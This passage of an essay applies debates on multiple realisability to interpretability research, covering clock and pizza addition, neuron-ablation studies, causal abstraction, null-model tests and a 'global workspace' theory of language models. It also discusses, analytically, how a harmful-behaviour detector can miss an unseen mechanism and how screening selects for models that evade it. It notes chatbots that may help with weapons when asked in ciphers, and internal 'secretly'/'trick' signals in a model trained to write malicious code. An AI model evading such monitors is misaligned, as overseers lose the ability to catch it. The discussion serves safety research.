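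Researchers studying a neural network are in the observer's position, because nobody wrote down in advance what "recognising a test" consists of. By looking at how one network does it, they might discover that the term covers two different things, or that the recognition depends on a cue they hadn't thought of. McGrath and Russin also reject the opposite inference, which William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale made in 1999. Neuroscience has often helped psychologists, but that doesn't show that only brains can have minds.

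### Two ways to add on a clock

The premise is easier to test in networks than in octopuses. A well-known early case is modular addition, in which numbers wrap round, so that 5 + 9 = 2 on a twelve-hour clock. Zhong and colleagues showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) that small networks trained on this task can learn either of two algorithms, both of which begin by placing the numbers round a circle.

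A network that uses the Clock algorithm adds the two angles. On a twelve-hour face, 5 is at 150° and 9 is at 270°. They add up to 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°, and 2 is at 60°. A network that uses the Pizza algorithm instead finds the point halfway along the straight line between the two numbers. That point lies in the direction of 7, at 210°, and doubling the angle gives 420° again. In general, if θ and φ are the angles of the two numbers, the midpoint is

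cos((θ − φ)/2) · [cos((θ + φ)/2), sin((θ + φ)/2)]

The factor at the front gives the midpoint's distance from the centre. It falls to zero when the numbers are opposite each other, as 5 and 11 are, and then the midpoint has no direction to double. Networks avoid this problem by using several circles that arrange the numbers differently. The two networks give the same answers but have different weak points, because a Pizza network's confidence in a sum still depends on how far apart the two numbers are, whereas a Clock network's doesn't.

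Ordinary language models are a less tidy case. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". Earlier researchers had found that two sizes of GPT-2 use the same circuit for this, and that the Pythia family of models uses a different one. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, devised a way to test whether two networks share an algorithm without first working out what it is. They make variants of each network by changing parts that play no role in the task, so the variants should share the original's algorithm. Then they check whether each network's internal representations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. A score of 1 means the two networks are indistinguishable by this comparison, and 0 means each is always closer to its own variants.

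Sun and Toneva first tried the method on 600 small networks whose algorithms they had written themselves. The networks checked whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and all were at least 96% accurate. Four of the six algorithms sorted the list, and the other two looked for duplicates by counting. Different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 with one another on average, but only 0.01 with the counting algorithms. On the sentence about John and Mary, the average score between GPT-2 and Pythia models was 0.13, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. A few pairs from different families scored higher than 0.13, and Sun and Toneva aren't sure why.

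Different networks sometimes perform the same task by different mechanisms, as Putnam and Fodor would expect. But the Pythia models seem to share a mechanism, even though the largest has more than fifteen times as many parameters as the smallest. If they do, someone who understood the smallest would know a good deal about the largest, and multiple realisability gives no reason to ignore that knowledge.

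### Backups inside one network

A single network can also contain several mechanisms for one job. Researchers who studied the John and Mary task in 2022 found that when they disabled the main attention heads, backup heads took over. In 2023, Thomas McGrath and colleagues found a similar effect in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla.

McGrath and colleagues asked a model to recall facts and measured each layer's importance in two ways: how much the layer contributed directly to the answer, and how much the answer changed when they removed the layer. The two measures disagreed for some layers, which contributed a great deal even though the model did almost as well without them. When one of these layers was removed, later layers compensated, typically restoring about 70% of the original output. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. It was surprising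 because the model had been trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages it to develop backups.

Self-repair makes it risky to infer a part's role from what happens when researchers remove it. Even if the behaviour continues, the part may have been producing it before the removal.

### Every subset of twelve neurons

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) examined redundancy in much finer detail. It started from a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire, which used a riddle about *The Lion King* whose answer is "Scar". When Goodfire removed a group of 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B, the model answered "Simba" instead, while removing 18 random neurons had little effect. Yavuz asked how much of such a group is necessary and whether other neurons could have done the same. A group of twelve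 neurons has only 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test them all.

In the first study, Yavuz tested a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers. He selected twelve neurons whose removal (setting their activations to zero) reduced the model's margin, the amount by which it scores the right answer above the wrong one. Removing all twelve cut the margin by 27%, while removing random neurons did almost nothing. The effects of removing each neuron alone added up almost exactly to the effect of removing them together. The same neurons also mattered when Yavuz rephrased the questions or asked ten new ones.

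When Yavuz replaced these neurons' activations with the values they take on *other* capital questions, the model's answers hardly changed. The neurons had nearly the same values whatever the question was, so the experiment gave no evidence that they carried anything about Paris in particular. Setting them to zero had removed a steady signal that the model's answers depended on. Most people would mistake the effect of removing that signal for evidence that the neurons help the model to recall capitals.

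The second study used two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" A model has to get from the film to Simba, and then from Simba to Scar. Yavuz asked three models for the main character alone, copied the activations of twelve selected neurons, and wrote them into the model while it answered the full question. In most cases the model then scored "Simba" above "Scar", which Yavuz calls a flip. Doing the same with twelve random neurons never produced a flip.

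| Model | Questions whose answer all twelve neurons flip | Smallest subset that flips an answer | Flipped questions where two subsets with no neuron in common each work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 6 neurons, depending on the question | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 8 neurons | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 1 to 7 neurons | 7 of 8 |

A flip rarely needed the whole group, and in 17 of the 28 flipped questions two separate sets of neurons could each produce one. Such pairs were more common when the model had been unsure of its answer. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions with a margin below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. (Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results, so this pattern needs checking on new questions.)

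These numbers show that a model can be pushed into saying "Simba" in several ways, but they don't show that it has several ways of working out "Scar". When two answers have almost the same score, many small pushes will reverse their order. Copying activations from an unrelated question also reduced the margin a lot, so part of the effect is general disruption. Yavuz identified the separate sets by their scores and didn't check that each makes the model write the other answer. Yavuz also worked alone, used about ten questions per model and tested no model above 1.7 billion parameters.

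Its warning about method is more secure, since one clear counterexample is enough to support it. A group of neurons can beat a random control and still have nothing to do with the content that researchers attribute to it.

### Jade

Kim accepts that different mechanisms can produce the same mental state, but he thinks Fodor drew the wrong conclusion from this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* says that Kim "effectively stood the argument on its head".

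His analogy is jade, which people once thought was a single mineral but which is really two, jadeite and nephrite, with different molecular structures. Suppose geologists have examined millions of pieces of jade and found them all green, so that "jade is green" looks as well confirmed as any law. They then find from their records that every piece was jadeite. They have excellent evidence that jadeite is green, but none about nephrite. Although every piece was both jade and green, observed jade is therefore poor evidence about unobserved jade, which means that the category isn't projectible.

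Kim argues that we can't fix this by treating all such categories as projectible, because then evidence would be far too easy to get. Block (1996), in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*, gives a medical example. Suppose ibuprofen helped all 50,000 people with arthritis in a study. Each of them is also a person with arthritis or lupus. If "arthritis or lupus" were projectible, the results would be evidence that ibuprofen helps everybody in that category, including people with lupus, although no one with lupus was in the study.

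Kim argues that splitting a category in this way casts doubt on generalisations about it only if the parts differ in a way that matters. Any category can be split. Every emerald is either African or non-African, for example, and nobody thinks that this casts doubt on "emeralds are green". Both groups have the same structure, and that structure makes them green. Splitting jade does cast doubt on generalisations about it, because its two kinds differ in structure, and a mineral's structure determines most of its other properties.

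Kim then applies this to minds. Suppose psychologists have confirmed that sharp pains at random intervals make people anxious, and that this is true because of how human brains are wired. If Martians feel pain through completely different wiring, the human evidence gives little reason to expect the same of them. So Fodor can't claim both that pain has laws and that its mechanisms are too unlike to form a physical kind. Pain covers exactly the same cases as those mechanisms, so if they are too unlike, pain is too mixed a category for laws, and if pain is uniform enough for laws, it is no longer clear why physics couldn't have a matching kind. Kim concludes that human psychology is possible because human brains happen to be similar, but that there is no general science of pain, only separate sciences of human pain, reptilian pain and so on, each of which can be explained by its own mechanism.

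This is a problem for instrumentalists too, because they need the cases in a safety decision to be like the ones already tested. If one mechanism produces the behaviour in tests and another produces it in use, the cases may differ in the only respect that matters, even if they look similar from outside.

### A detector that meets two mechanisms

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a harmful behaviour can come from either of two mechanisms, A and B. A detector catches 98% of the cases that come from A and 30% of those that come from B. Its developers don't know that there are two mechanisms, and 95% of the cases in their test set happen to come from A. The detector's overall score is

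0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.946

or 94.6%. After release, half of the cases come from B, and the score falls to

0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.64

The developers expected to miss about one case in 19, and they now miss more than one in three. The detector has not changed, and their arithmetic was correct. More testing with the same mix of cases would only have made them more confident in the 94.6% figure.

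In general, if a share *q* of cases comes from B, the detector catches a share 0.98 − 0.68*q* of all cases. The danger comes from the 0.68 gap between the two catch rates. If the detector caught 95% of the B cases, it would catch 96.5% of an even mix, and nobody would need to worry about which mechanism was at work. Multiple realisability is harmless when the mechanisms share whatever the detector responds to.

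Using the detector can also change the mix of mechanisms. Suppose developers use it to reject faulty models, and they run it on 1,000 faulty models with the same mix as the test set. It misses 19 of the 950 with mechanism A and 35 of the 50 with mechanism B. Mechanism B's share of the faulty models therefore rises from 5% before screening to about 65% among those that pass, so the detector's good performance on the original group is only weak evidence of how well it would work on the models that remain.

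### Why unlike mechanisms might still behave alike

Fodor answered Kim in a second paper, *Special sciences* (1997). Block reports one of his replies, that jade and pain are different sorts of category. Jade is a closed category, because only jadeite and nephrite count, while pain is an open one, because a silicon creature might feel pain even if no such creature exists. Block thinks this makes Fodor's position worse, and he seems right. If the next case may involve a mechanism nobody has seen, we have even less reason to expect it to resemble the last.

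Fodor also asked why there is "anything except physics" if physics is complete, by which he meant how there could be independent laws of economics or psychology. Loewer (2019), in *Why is there Anything Except Physics*, finds that Fodor wavers between a claim about what people can know and a claim about what laws there are. Loewer thinks the second claim answers the question in a sense, but he calls it "immensely implausible". Neither version would help a safety team much, because the team needs a reason to expect that different mechanisms will behave alike in the cases it cares about.

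Block offers two such reasons. The first, which he calls the Disney Principle, is that the laws of nature limit how many ways there are to build a thinker. Teacups think and talk in Disney films, but a real thinker needs more structure than a teacup has. The second is that evolution, learning and deliberate design push different mechanisms towards the same results. For example, eyes that evolved separately all have to carry light to a sensitive surface without losing the information in it, and only some materials are transparent enough.

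These pressures produce only some similarities. Block contrasts a finding about perception with one about pain. The psychologist Roger Shepard found that pigeons judging colours and people judging Morse code generalise from one stimulus to another according to the same curve. A good engineer would build that curve into an artificial creature, so we can expect to find it in perceivers we haven't studied. Some pilots in the Second World War felt the pain of old dental work when they flew in unpressurised planes. This is probably an accident of human wiring, so we shouldn't expect it in a creature wired differently. Block concludes that a category can be projectible for some properties but not others, and to different degrees. He even thinks that green jadeite is slight evidence about nephrite, because there are only so many ways to make a stone that looks like jade.

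The two algorithms for modular addition fit his view well. Training rewarded correct sums, so both kinds of network produce them, and a tester could safely project "adds correctly" from one to the other. Training put less pressure on how a network's confidence varies from sum to sum, and there the two kinds differ. By the same reasoning, chatbots with different mechanisms would probably all refuse plainly worded requests for help with a weapon, because developers train them to do so. Their responses to requests in an unusual cipher are more likely to be by-products of their particular mechanisms. Unfortunately, safety decisions often depend on how chatbots handle requests of this second sort. Block also admits that nobody knows how tightly the laws of nature constrain the ways to build a mind.

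The philosopher Robert Batterman replied to Kim with a case from physics in *Multiple Realizability and Universality* (2000). As a fluid nears its critical point, where liquid and gas become indistinguishable, the difference in density between the liquid and the gas shrinks. It shrinks according to the same mathematical law in fluids made of very different molecules. Physicists explain this using renormalisation, a technique that repeatedly averages over small-scale detail, to show that the differences between the molecules stop mattering.

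This is the best reply to Kim, because it shows that a generalisation can be reliable across unlike mechanisms and explains why. But as with Israeli and Goldenfeld's coarse rules, the confidence comes from knowledge of the lower level. Physicists know which differences between molecules they can ignore because they worked out what those differences do. Nobody has a comparable result for language models, so an instrumentalist can't justify confidence in the same way.

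### The same premise against mechanistic methods

Some AI safety researchers use multiple realisability for the opposite purpose, as an objection to mechanistic interpretability. Mechanistic researchers usually assume that they can explain what a network does by dividing it into parts and intervening on them one at a time. The critics reply that self-repair disrupts this procedure. When later layers compensate for one that has been removed, the experiment measures a network that has already adjusted, so it can't directly show what the layer did before. And if several mechanisms can produce a behaviour, a developer who understands only one of them won't know how to stop it. The critics expect the problem to grow as networks become larger.

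This is a fair objection to naive uses of ablation, but the evidence for it comes from mechanistic research. McGrath and colleagues discovered self-repair and measured its size by comparing a layer's direct contribution with the effect of removing it. A researcher who knows about the backups can look for them or disable several parts at once.

Nor does the objection help high-level theories. Suppose a developer subtracts a direction from a model's activations, sees a harmful behaviour stop, and concludes that the model no longer has the goal behind it. A second route to the same behaviour would make that conclusion false, just as it would make a one-circuit explanation incomplete. (Several explanations can also fit a single mechanism equally well, which is a separate difficulty.)

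The premise that many mechanisms can do one job therefore favours neither side until we know what the mechanisms have in common. If they share the features that matter for a decision, a high-level theory of one should carry over to the others, along with much of what researchers learn by studying its parts. Otherwise, a theory's record on one mechanism is weak evidence of how well it will work on the next, and a detailed account of one won't explain the others.

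Finding out which is true requires some knowledge of mechanisms, but possibly not much. Sun and Toneva's method compares two networks without describing the algorithm of either, although they have tried it only on simple tasks and fairly small models. The developers of the imaginary detector would need to discover that there are two mechanisms, find a way to sort some of their cases by mechanism, and measure the catch rate for each group. They wouldn't need a full account of A or B.

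## Testing whether a theory describes what the network computes

A realist can offer evidence for a high-level theory without reverse-engineering the whole network. Researchers can check whether the theory shortens the description of the data, whether interventions on the network have the effects the theory predicts, and whether the same method would also support the theory in a network where it must be false.

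### Patterns that shorten a description

Dennett's later realism rests on a definition from his paper *Real Patterns* (1991). A pattern exists in some data if some description of the data is shorter than an item-by-item list of them. The description may contain mistakes, as long as the description and its corrections together are still shorter than the list.

Suppose researchers send a chatbot 1,000 requests and it refuses half of them. Recording each answer takes one bit, so the full list takes 1,000 bits. A theory that gets 95% of the answers right leaves 50 mistakes, and a list of which answers to correct takes about

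1,000 × (−0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95) ≈ 286 bits

The theory therefore describes a real pattern if it can be stated in fewer than 714 bits, which allows 89 characters at eight bits each. "The model refuses any request that would help someone to hurt people" is short enough, at 68 characters.

The sentence is short only for a reader who already knows what counts as hurting people. Spelling that out for a computer could take far more than 714 bits, so whether the theory passes depends on the language we measure it in. The choice of language matters less with more data, because the saving grows with the number of answers while the theory stays the same length. But more data also makes the test very easy to pass. Over a million evenly split answers, a theory that is right 51% of the time saves about 289 bits, so it counts as a real pattern if it fits into 36 characters.

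How much a theory's accuracy tells us also depends on how predictable the answers are without it. If the chatbot refuses 5% of requests, recording the answers takes only 286 bits even with no theory. "It always complies" is then right 95% of the time, and a more elaborate theory with the same accuracy adds nothing.

The main problem for safety decisions is that all the harm may occur in the exceptions. Suppose that five of the theory's 50 mistakes occur on requests in an unusual cipher, and the chatbot responds to these by helping to build a weapon. Adding a clause about ciphers would cut the mistakes to 45 and the corrections to about 265 bits. That saves 22 bits, which is too few to encode even three characters, so the shortest description omits the clause that a safety team would most want in the theory.

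Dennett accepted that two theories can describe different real patterns in the same data, each with its own mistakes, and that there may be no further fact about which theory is correct. A pattern in a model's answers can't show how the model produced them, so a claim about what a network computes has to be tested on the network's internals.

### Swapping the middle of a sum

Causal abstraction is a formal relation between a theory and a network that holds when interventions on one match interventions on the other. Take a network that adds three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*. The theory is that it first works out *a* + *b*, holds the result in a certain group of neurons, and then adds *c*. Researchers can test this as follows:

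1. They run the network on (4, 5, 6) and record the activations of the group, which should stand for 9.
2. They run it on (1, 2, 3), for which the answer is normally 6.
3. During the second run, they overwrite the group's activations with the recorded ones.
4. If the theory is right, the network now answers 9 + 3 = 12.

This is an interchange intervention. The table shows that an answer of 12 rules out some rival theories, but fewer than one might expect. The last column is for the same test with activations recorded from (4, 7, 9).

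| What the group of neurons really holds | Answer with activations from (4, 5, 6) | Answer with activations from (4, 7, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 12 | 14 |
| *b* + *c* | 12 | 17 |
| *a* + *c* | 12 | 15 |
| The finished total | 15 | 20 |
| Nothing that the network uses | 6 | 6 |

The first pair of inputs can't distinguish the three partial sums, because each number in (4, 5, 6) is exactly three more than its counterpart in (1, 2, 3). Researchers therefore use many pairs. Interchange accuracy is the share of pairs for which the network's answer after the intervention matches the theory's:

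accuracy = (1/*N*²) Σ 1[theory's answer for (*x*, *y*) = network's answer for (*x*, *y*)]

Here *x* is the input the network is running on, *y* is the input that supplies the copied value, *N* is the number of possible inputs, and 1[…] is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If *a*, *b* and *c* can each be any digit from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 inputs and a million pairs. A theory that the network computes *a* + *b*, when it actually computes *b* + *c*, would match on only 6.7% of the pairs, so a score near 100% would be good evidence for a theory. When a task has too many inputs to test every pair, researchers estimate the score from a sample.

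Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the general requirement as

τ(Run(*L*ᵢ)) = Run(*H*ω₍ᵢ₎)

*L* is the network, *H* is the theory written as a small causal model, and *i* is an intervention on the network. The map ω translates that intervention into the theory's terms, and τ translates the network's state. Applying *i* to *L* and then translating the resulting state with τ must give the same result as translating *i* with ω and applying it to *H*. The theory may ignore most of what goes on in the network, but it must be right about what would happen if someone changed the parts it mentions.

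The network rarely represents each of the theory's variables in its own group of neurons. Geiger and colleagues describe networks trained on a task from animal psychology. Given two pairs of objects, the network must classify whether both pairs have the same relation, where the relation is either "same" or "different". Psychologists had proposed a simple method, which is to compare the objects within each pair and then compare the two results. Researchers couldn't match the results of the within-pair comparisons to any set of neurons, but they found a match after rotating the activation space so that each new axis was a mixture of neurons. The test therefore depends on how researchers choose to map the theory's variables to the network's activations, and this mapping can be simple or complicated.

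### Any network, any algorithm

The test is worthless if researchers can choose any mapping. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be mapped perfectly onto any algorithm for its task. The main assumptions are that different inputs leave different activations in every layer, and that each layer's activations can lead to every possible output.

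If every input produces distinct activations, as the proof assumes, a complex enough mapping can recover the input from the activations, compute what the algorithm would have computed, and label the activations with the result. If a layer's activations can produce any output, as the proof also assumes, the mapping can find activations that produce the algorithm's answer after an intervention. The mapping then implements the algorithm itself, even if the network doesn't.

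Sutter and colleagues also showed this in practice. On the sentence about John and Mary, their flexible mappings reached 100% interchange accuracy in language models with random weights, and they also matched the algorithm to the smallest trained Pythia models. Neither kind of model can do the task. On the task with two pairs of objects, flexible mappings scored over 80% in random networks. Earlier researchers had found that the first layer of a trained network was easier to match than later ones, which seemed to show where the comparison takes place. The difference disappeared when Sutter and colleagues used more powerful mappings.

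The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised this problem in 1988, when he argued that, on a naive account of computation, an ordinary object such as a rock runs every simple program. If we label the first in a series of the rock's physical states with the program's first state, the second with its second, and so on, the rock's history becomes a run of the program. David Chalmers and others replied that the labels must also hold for what would have happened with other inputs, and that separate parts of the program must correspond to separate parts of the object. Geiger and colleagues point out that the new proof is stronger than Putnam's argument because it meets requirements of this kind.

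The mathematician Max Newman raised a similar objection in 1928 to Bertrand Russell's view that science reveals only the structure of the world. Newman observed that, given enough objects, we can always define a relation among them with the required structure. If we say only that such a relation exists, we say little more than how many objects there are. Structural realists about neural networks face the same objection, so they have to say which relations count.

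Most researchers avoid the problem by allowing only linear mappings, such as rotations, under which a random network generally fails the test. But nobody has shown that networks store everything linearly, and small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences have developed "onion" representations that no linear mapping can decode. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma, because a linear mapping may miss structure that the network has, while an unrestricted one finds structure that isn't there. They know of no principled way to balance a mapping's complexity against its accuracy. We could penalize a mapping for its length, as Dennett's definition penalizes a theory, but we would again have to choose a language in which to measure that length.

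More encouragingly, they found that as training progressed, simpler mappings were enough to match the Pythia models perfectly to the algorithm. The complexity of the mapping may therefore provide information that a score of 100% alone does not.

### Too many explanations for a tiny network

Strict mappings don't guarantee a single answer either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

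They searched the network in two ways. First, they looked for circuits that give the right answers on their own and found 85 perfect ones. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in all. Second, they started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched each step under interchange interventions. Both algorithms matched perfectly, in 159 different ways.

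When Méloux and colleagues widened the networks' hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, up to about four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

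These counts exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. For another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list all the mappings they counted as valid. The search for circuits in this network gave 114,230 interpretations, but only four of 56 formulas passed the interchange test, and these four had 12 valid mappings in total. In all 12, one particular neuron separates the case where both inputs are 1 from the other three cases, and two other neurons each separate the case where both are 0. The mappings differ in which value is called "yes", which of the two interchangeable neurons does which job, and whether an extra later step is counted, and some of these differences are little more than notation.

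XOR is also an easy test to pass, because it has only four inputs. A theory has to get 16 pairs of inputs right for each variable, compared with a million for the sum of three digits. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may behave differently, but say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales should explain why. That seems fair. Large networks perform more varied tasks, which should rule out some explanations, but they also contain far more places where a rival explanation could fit.

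*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a simple example of a network that several circuits explain equally well. The network copies its input *X*, which is 0 or 1, into two nodes, *A* and *B*, and answers 1 if either is 1. Removing either node leaves every answer correct, so three circuits explain the network perfectly: *A* alone, *B* alone, and both together. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't single one out, since *A* alone and *B* alone are equally simple.

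A different experiment settles which circuit is correct. If we set *A* to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1. The circuit containing only *B* predicts 0, so it is wrong. Setting *B* to 1 rules out the circuit containing only *A* in the same way, which leaves the circuit with both nodes. Richer interventions can thus identify the correct circuit when a preference for simplicity can't. But here we knew which interventions to try. In a large network with backups that become active only in certain contexts, most of the difficulty is in finding the right intervention.

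### Dead salmon and random networks

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using standard software, they found places in the salmon's brain where the measured activity had a statistically significant relationship to the pictures. They had deliberately made the mistake of testing many places without correcting for the number of tests. At a 5% significance threshold, testing 10,000 places with no real effect produces about 500 false positives.

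Interpretability researchers should test a method on a null model, a system in which the method's finding must be false. Probes, sparse autoencoders, circuit searches and causal abstraction have already produced plausible-looking results on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this into a statistical test. Researchers apply their method to the trained network and record a score *T*, such as a probe's accuracy. Then they apply it in exactly the same way to *B* randomised versions of the network. The *p*-value is

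*p* = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least *T*) / (*B* + 1)

If three of 100 random networks do as well as the trained one, *p* is 4/101, or about 0.04. The test is valid for any number of random networks, but a small number limits how strong the evidence can be. With 20 random networks, the lowest possible *p* is 1/21, just under 0.05.

The paper reports three trials of the test, each with 100 randomised networks:

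| What the probe looked for | Compared with guessing | Compared with randomised networks |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive (BERT, an older language model) | Every layer does much better | No layer is significantly better |
| The grammatical category of each word (BERT) | Better, with a peak in the middle layers | Only the middle layers are better |
| The latitude and longitude of a named place (Pythia, 160 million parameters) | Much better, even before the first layer | The trained layers are better, clearly so by the end |

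In the third trial, the randomised networks kept their trained word vectors, and only the layers above were random. The word vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. A researcher who compared the final layer only with guessing would have credited the layers with producing a map of the world, although most of the location information was already in the word vectors.

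One can read from BERT's activations whether a review is positive, but the film-review result means that the probe's accuracy isn't evidence of something the network computed. A review's words reveal a good deal about its verdict, and even random layers preserve much of the information in the words.

Random weights are also only one possible null model, and a lenient one. A theory can easily fit a trained network better than a random one, even if the trained network has learned something other than what the theory claims. The paper suggests other null models, such as randomising a single block of layers, shuffling the labels, or using a partly trained version of the same network, each of which rules out a different rival explanation. Yavuz's "capital" neurons, for example, did better than random neurons but failed a comparison with other questions about capitals.

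### Which mappings to allow

Researchers still need to decide how complicated a mapping may be. Geiger and colleagues think the answer depends on what the explanation is for. Their deliberately awkward example is a circuit for the task with two pairs of objects that computes the final answer directly from all four objects, without comparing the second pair separately. A suitable mapping still translates this circuit into the psychologists' method. But to "set" the result of comparing the first pair, an experimenter has to replace the rule that produces the answer with one that uses only the second pair, and this replacement adds the separate comparison that the original circuit lacked.

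Geiger and colleagues are inclined to accept even this translation if the aim is to explain only one precisely defined behaviour. The translation correctly predicts what would happen under the specified changes, and an experimenter can use it to control the circuit. An interventionist view judges explanations by such predictions, so it gives little reason to require more.

The answer changes if we want to predict new cases. Suppose a child has learned the task with shapes and faces, and we explain this by saying that she compares the items in each pair and then compares the results. We would expect her to cope with up and down arrows as soon as she can tell them apart, because the method doesn't depend on what the objects are. The explanation supports this prediction only if her brain feeds arrows into the same comparison, and a mapping pieced together to fit shapes and faces gives no reason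 to think it does. Geiger and colleagues conclude that the mapping should use representations "native to how the system works", and that identifying these requires some knowledge of how the system learns.

This is the right answer for safety decisions, which nearly always concern new cases. But it is less definite than it sounds, because we can't tell whether a representation is native just by looking at it. Linear mappings are a reasonable first guess for language models, since as of 2025 Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly. They expect the best restriction to differ between kinds of system, perhaps sharply between brains and AI models.

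Researchers can at least test this guess by choosing a mapping on one set of inputs, freezing it, and measuring interchange accuracy on inputs of a different kind. Jing Huang and others did something close to this in 2025. They used linear mappings to locate the variables in language models' computations, then used those variables to predict how well the models would do on altered versions of a task, such as when a question about whether a price lies between two numbers switches from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira. The variables helped predict success where other methods could fail. Passing such a test provides some reason to trust a mapping, beyond what a perfect score on the original inputs could provide.

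### A global workspace in Claude?

These tests can be applied to a recent theory from Anthropic about language models. The theory draws on global workspace theory in neuroscience, according to which the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, mostly outside awareness, and information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that many of these processes can read. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) claim that a small, privileged set of representations plays a similar role in language models. On their account, a model can report, deliberately control and reason with these representations, while a much larger amount of processing goes on without them.

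They make no claim about subjective experience, and they don't claim that a model shares the brain's architecture. For example, a language model has no obvious separate input processors, and information passes through its layers in one direction during each step, whereas signals in the brain's workspace travel in loops.

To find the workspace they invented the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It estimates which words an activation would, on average, make the model more likely to say, either now or later. For each layer ℓ they calculate how much a small change in the activations *h*ℓ changes the activations in the final layer, and average the results over 1,000 prompts and over all later positions in the text:

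*J*ℓ = average of ∂*h*(final) / ∂*h*ℓ

The lens multiplies an activation by *J*ℓ and treats the product as if it came from the final layer, which gives a score for each word in the model's vocabulary. It also assigns each word a direction in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues use the name J-space for the set of activations that are mixtures of a few such directions. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted, but the lens showed words such as "thoughts", "halfway" and "done" that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

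The theory shortens the description by replacing five separate claims with one. Gurnee and colleagues picked out the J-space only by its connection with what a model might say. They then found that the same representations respond to instructions to think about something, take part in silent reasoning, serve many different tasks, and make up a small part of the whole. Listing the representations behind each ability separately would require a longer description. These were also risky predictions, because the selection method didn't guarantee them.

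The description has exceptions, as Dennett would expect. The basic lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and many important concepts take several. Someone using the lens could therefore miss a model's harmful plan if it had no one-word name, although extensions of the method cover some longer phrases. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the number of directions allowed in a mixture is somewhat arbitrary.

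*Do interventions match?* The theory has advantages here because the lens is linear and its directions come from the network's own derivatives. Nobody fitted them to make a favoured algorithm succeed, so the proof that any algorithm can be made to fit when the mapping is chosen freely doesn't count against them. Gurnee and colleagues also report that when they suppress a model's J-space, it still speaks fluently and understands its input but struggles with more complex silent reasoning.

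Some of the causal evidence is weaker than it looks. The lens selects directions by their effect on the output, so we would expect pushing along them to change the output. The suppression experiment is better evidence because it distinguishes the theory from the more mundane explanation that J-space directions are just the ones with the largest effects. If that explanation were right, we would expect suppressing them to damage the model's fluency at least as much as its reasoning.

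The workspace claim is also too general to have an interchange accuracy of its own, because it doesn't specify which variable should take which value. Researchers have to combine it with a theory of a particular task. On Yavuz's question about *The Lion King*, for example, a model might hold "Simba" in its J-space before answering "Scar", who killed Simba's father. Replacing "Simba" with "Hamlet" should then produce "Claudius". Researchers can use the lens to make this swap by exchanging an activation's components along the two words' directions and leaving the rest unchanged. A high success rate over many such questions, with the pairs chosen in advance, would be strong evidence that the model reasons through the J-space on them, though another set of representations might pass the test equally well.

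*Would the method find a workspace where there is none?* A network with random weights is a poor null model for this theory because it can't reason or follow instructions, so it lacks most of the abilities the theory describes. A more demanding test compares the workspace directions with other sets of directions in the same trained network, matched in number and in their effect on the output. Gurnee and colleagues make a comparison of this general type, reporting that J-lens directions interact with the network's weights more broadly than its other representations do.

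The salmon's lesson applies most directly to reading the word lists. In a network with 50 layers, a prompt of 100 tokens produces 5,000 lists. If each list shows five words, a researcher has 25,000 words to look through, and some will seem meaningful by chance. Finding "secretly" or "trick" among them is weak evidence unless the researcher named the words beforehand or checked how often they turn up on innocent prompts. Gurnee and colleagues found those two words in a model that had been trained to write malicious code, so they already knew the right answer, which an auditor of a new model would not.

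They also tested a prediction that doesn't depend on reading the lists. If a model reasons with representations of what it might say, then changing what it would say if interrupted should change what it does when nobody interrupts. They trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved in uninterrupted conversations, which it had not been directly trained on, and removing the new representations from the J-space largely undid the improvement. This is the most persuasive result described here, because few rival theories would have predicted it. A sceptic could still argue that the training taught ethical behaviour in a more ordinary way and that the J-space merely carries part of what the model learned.

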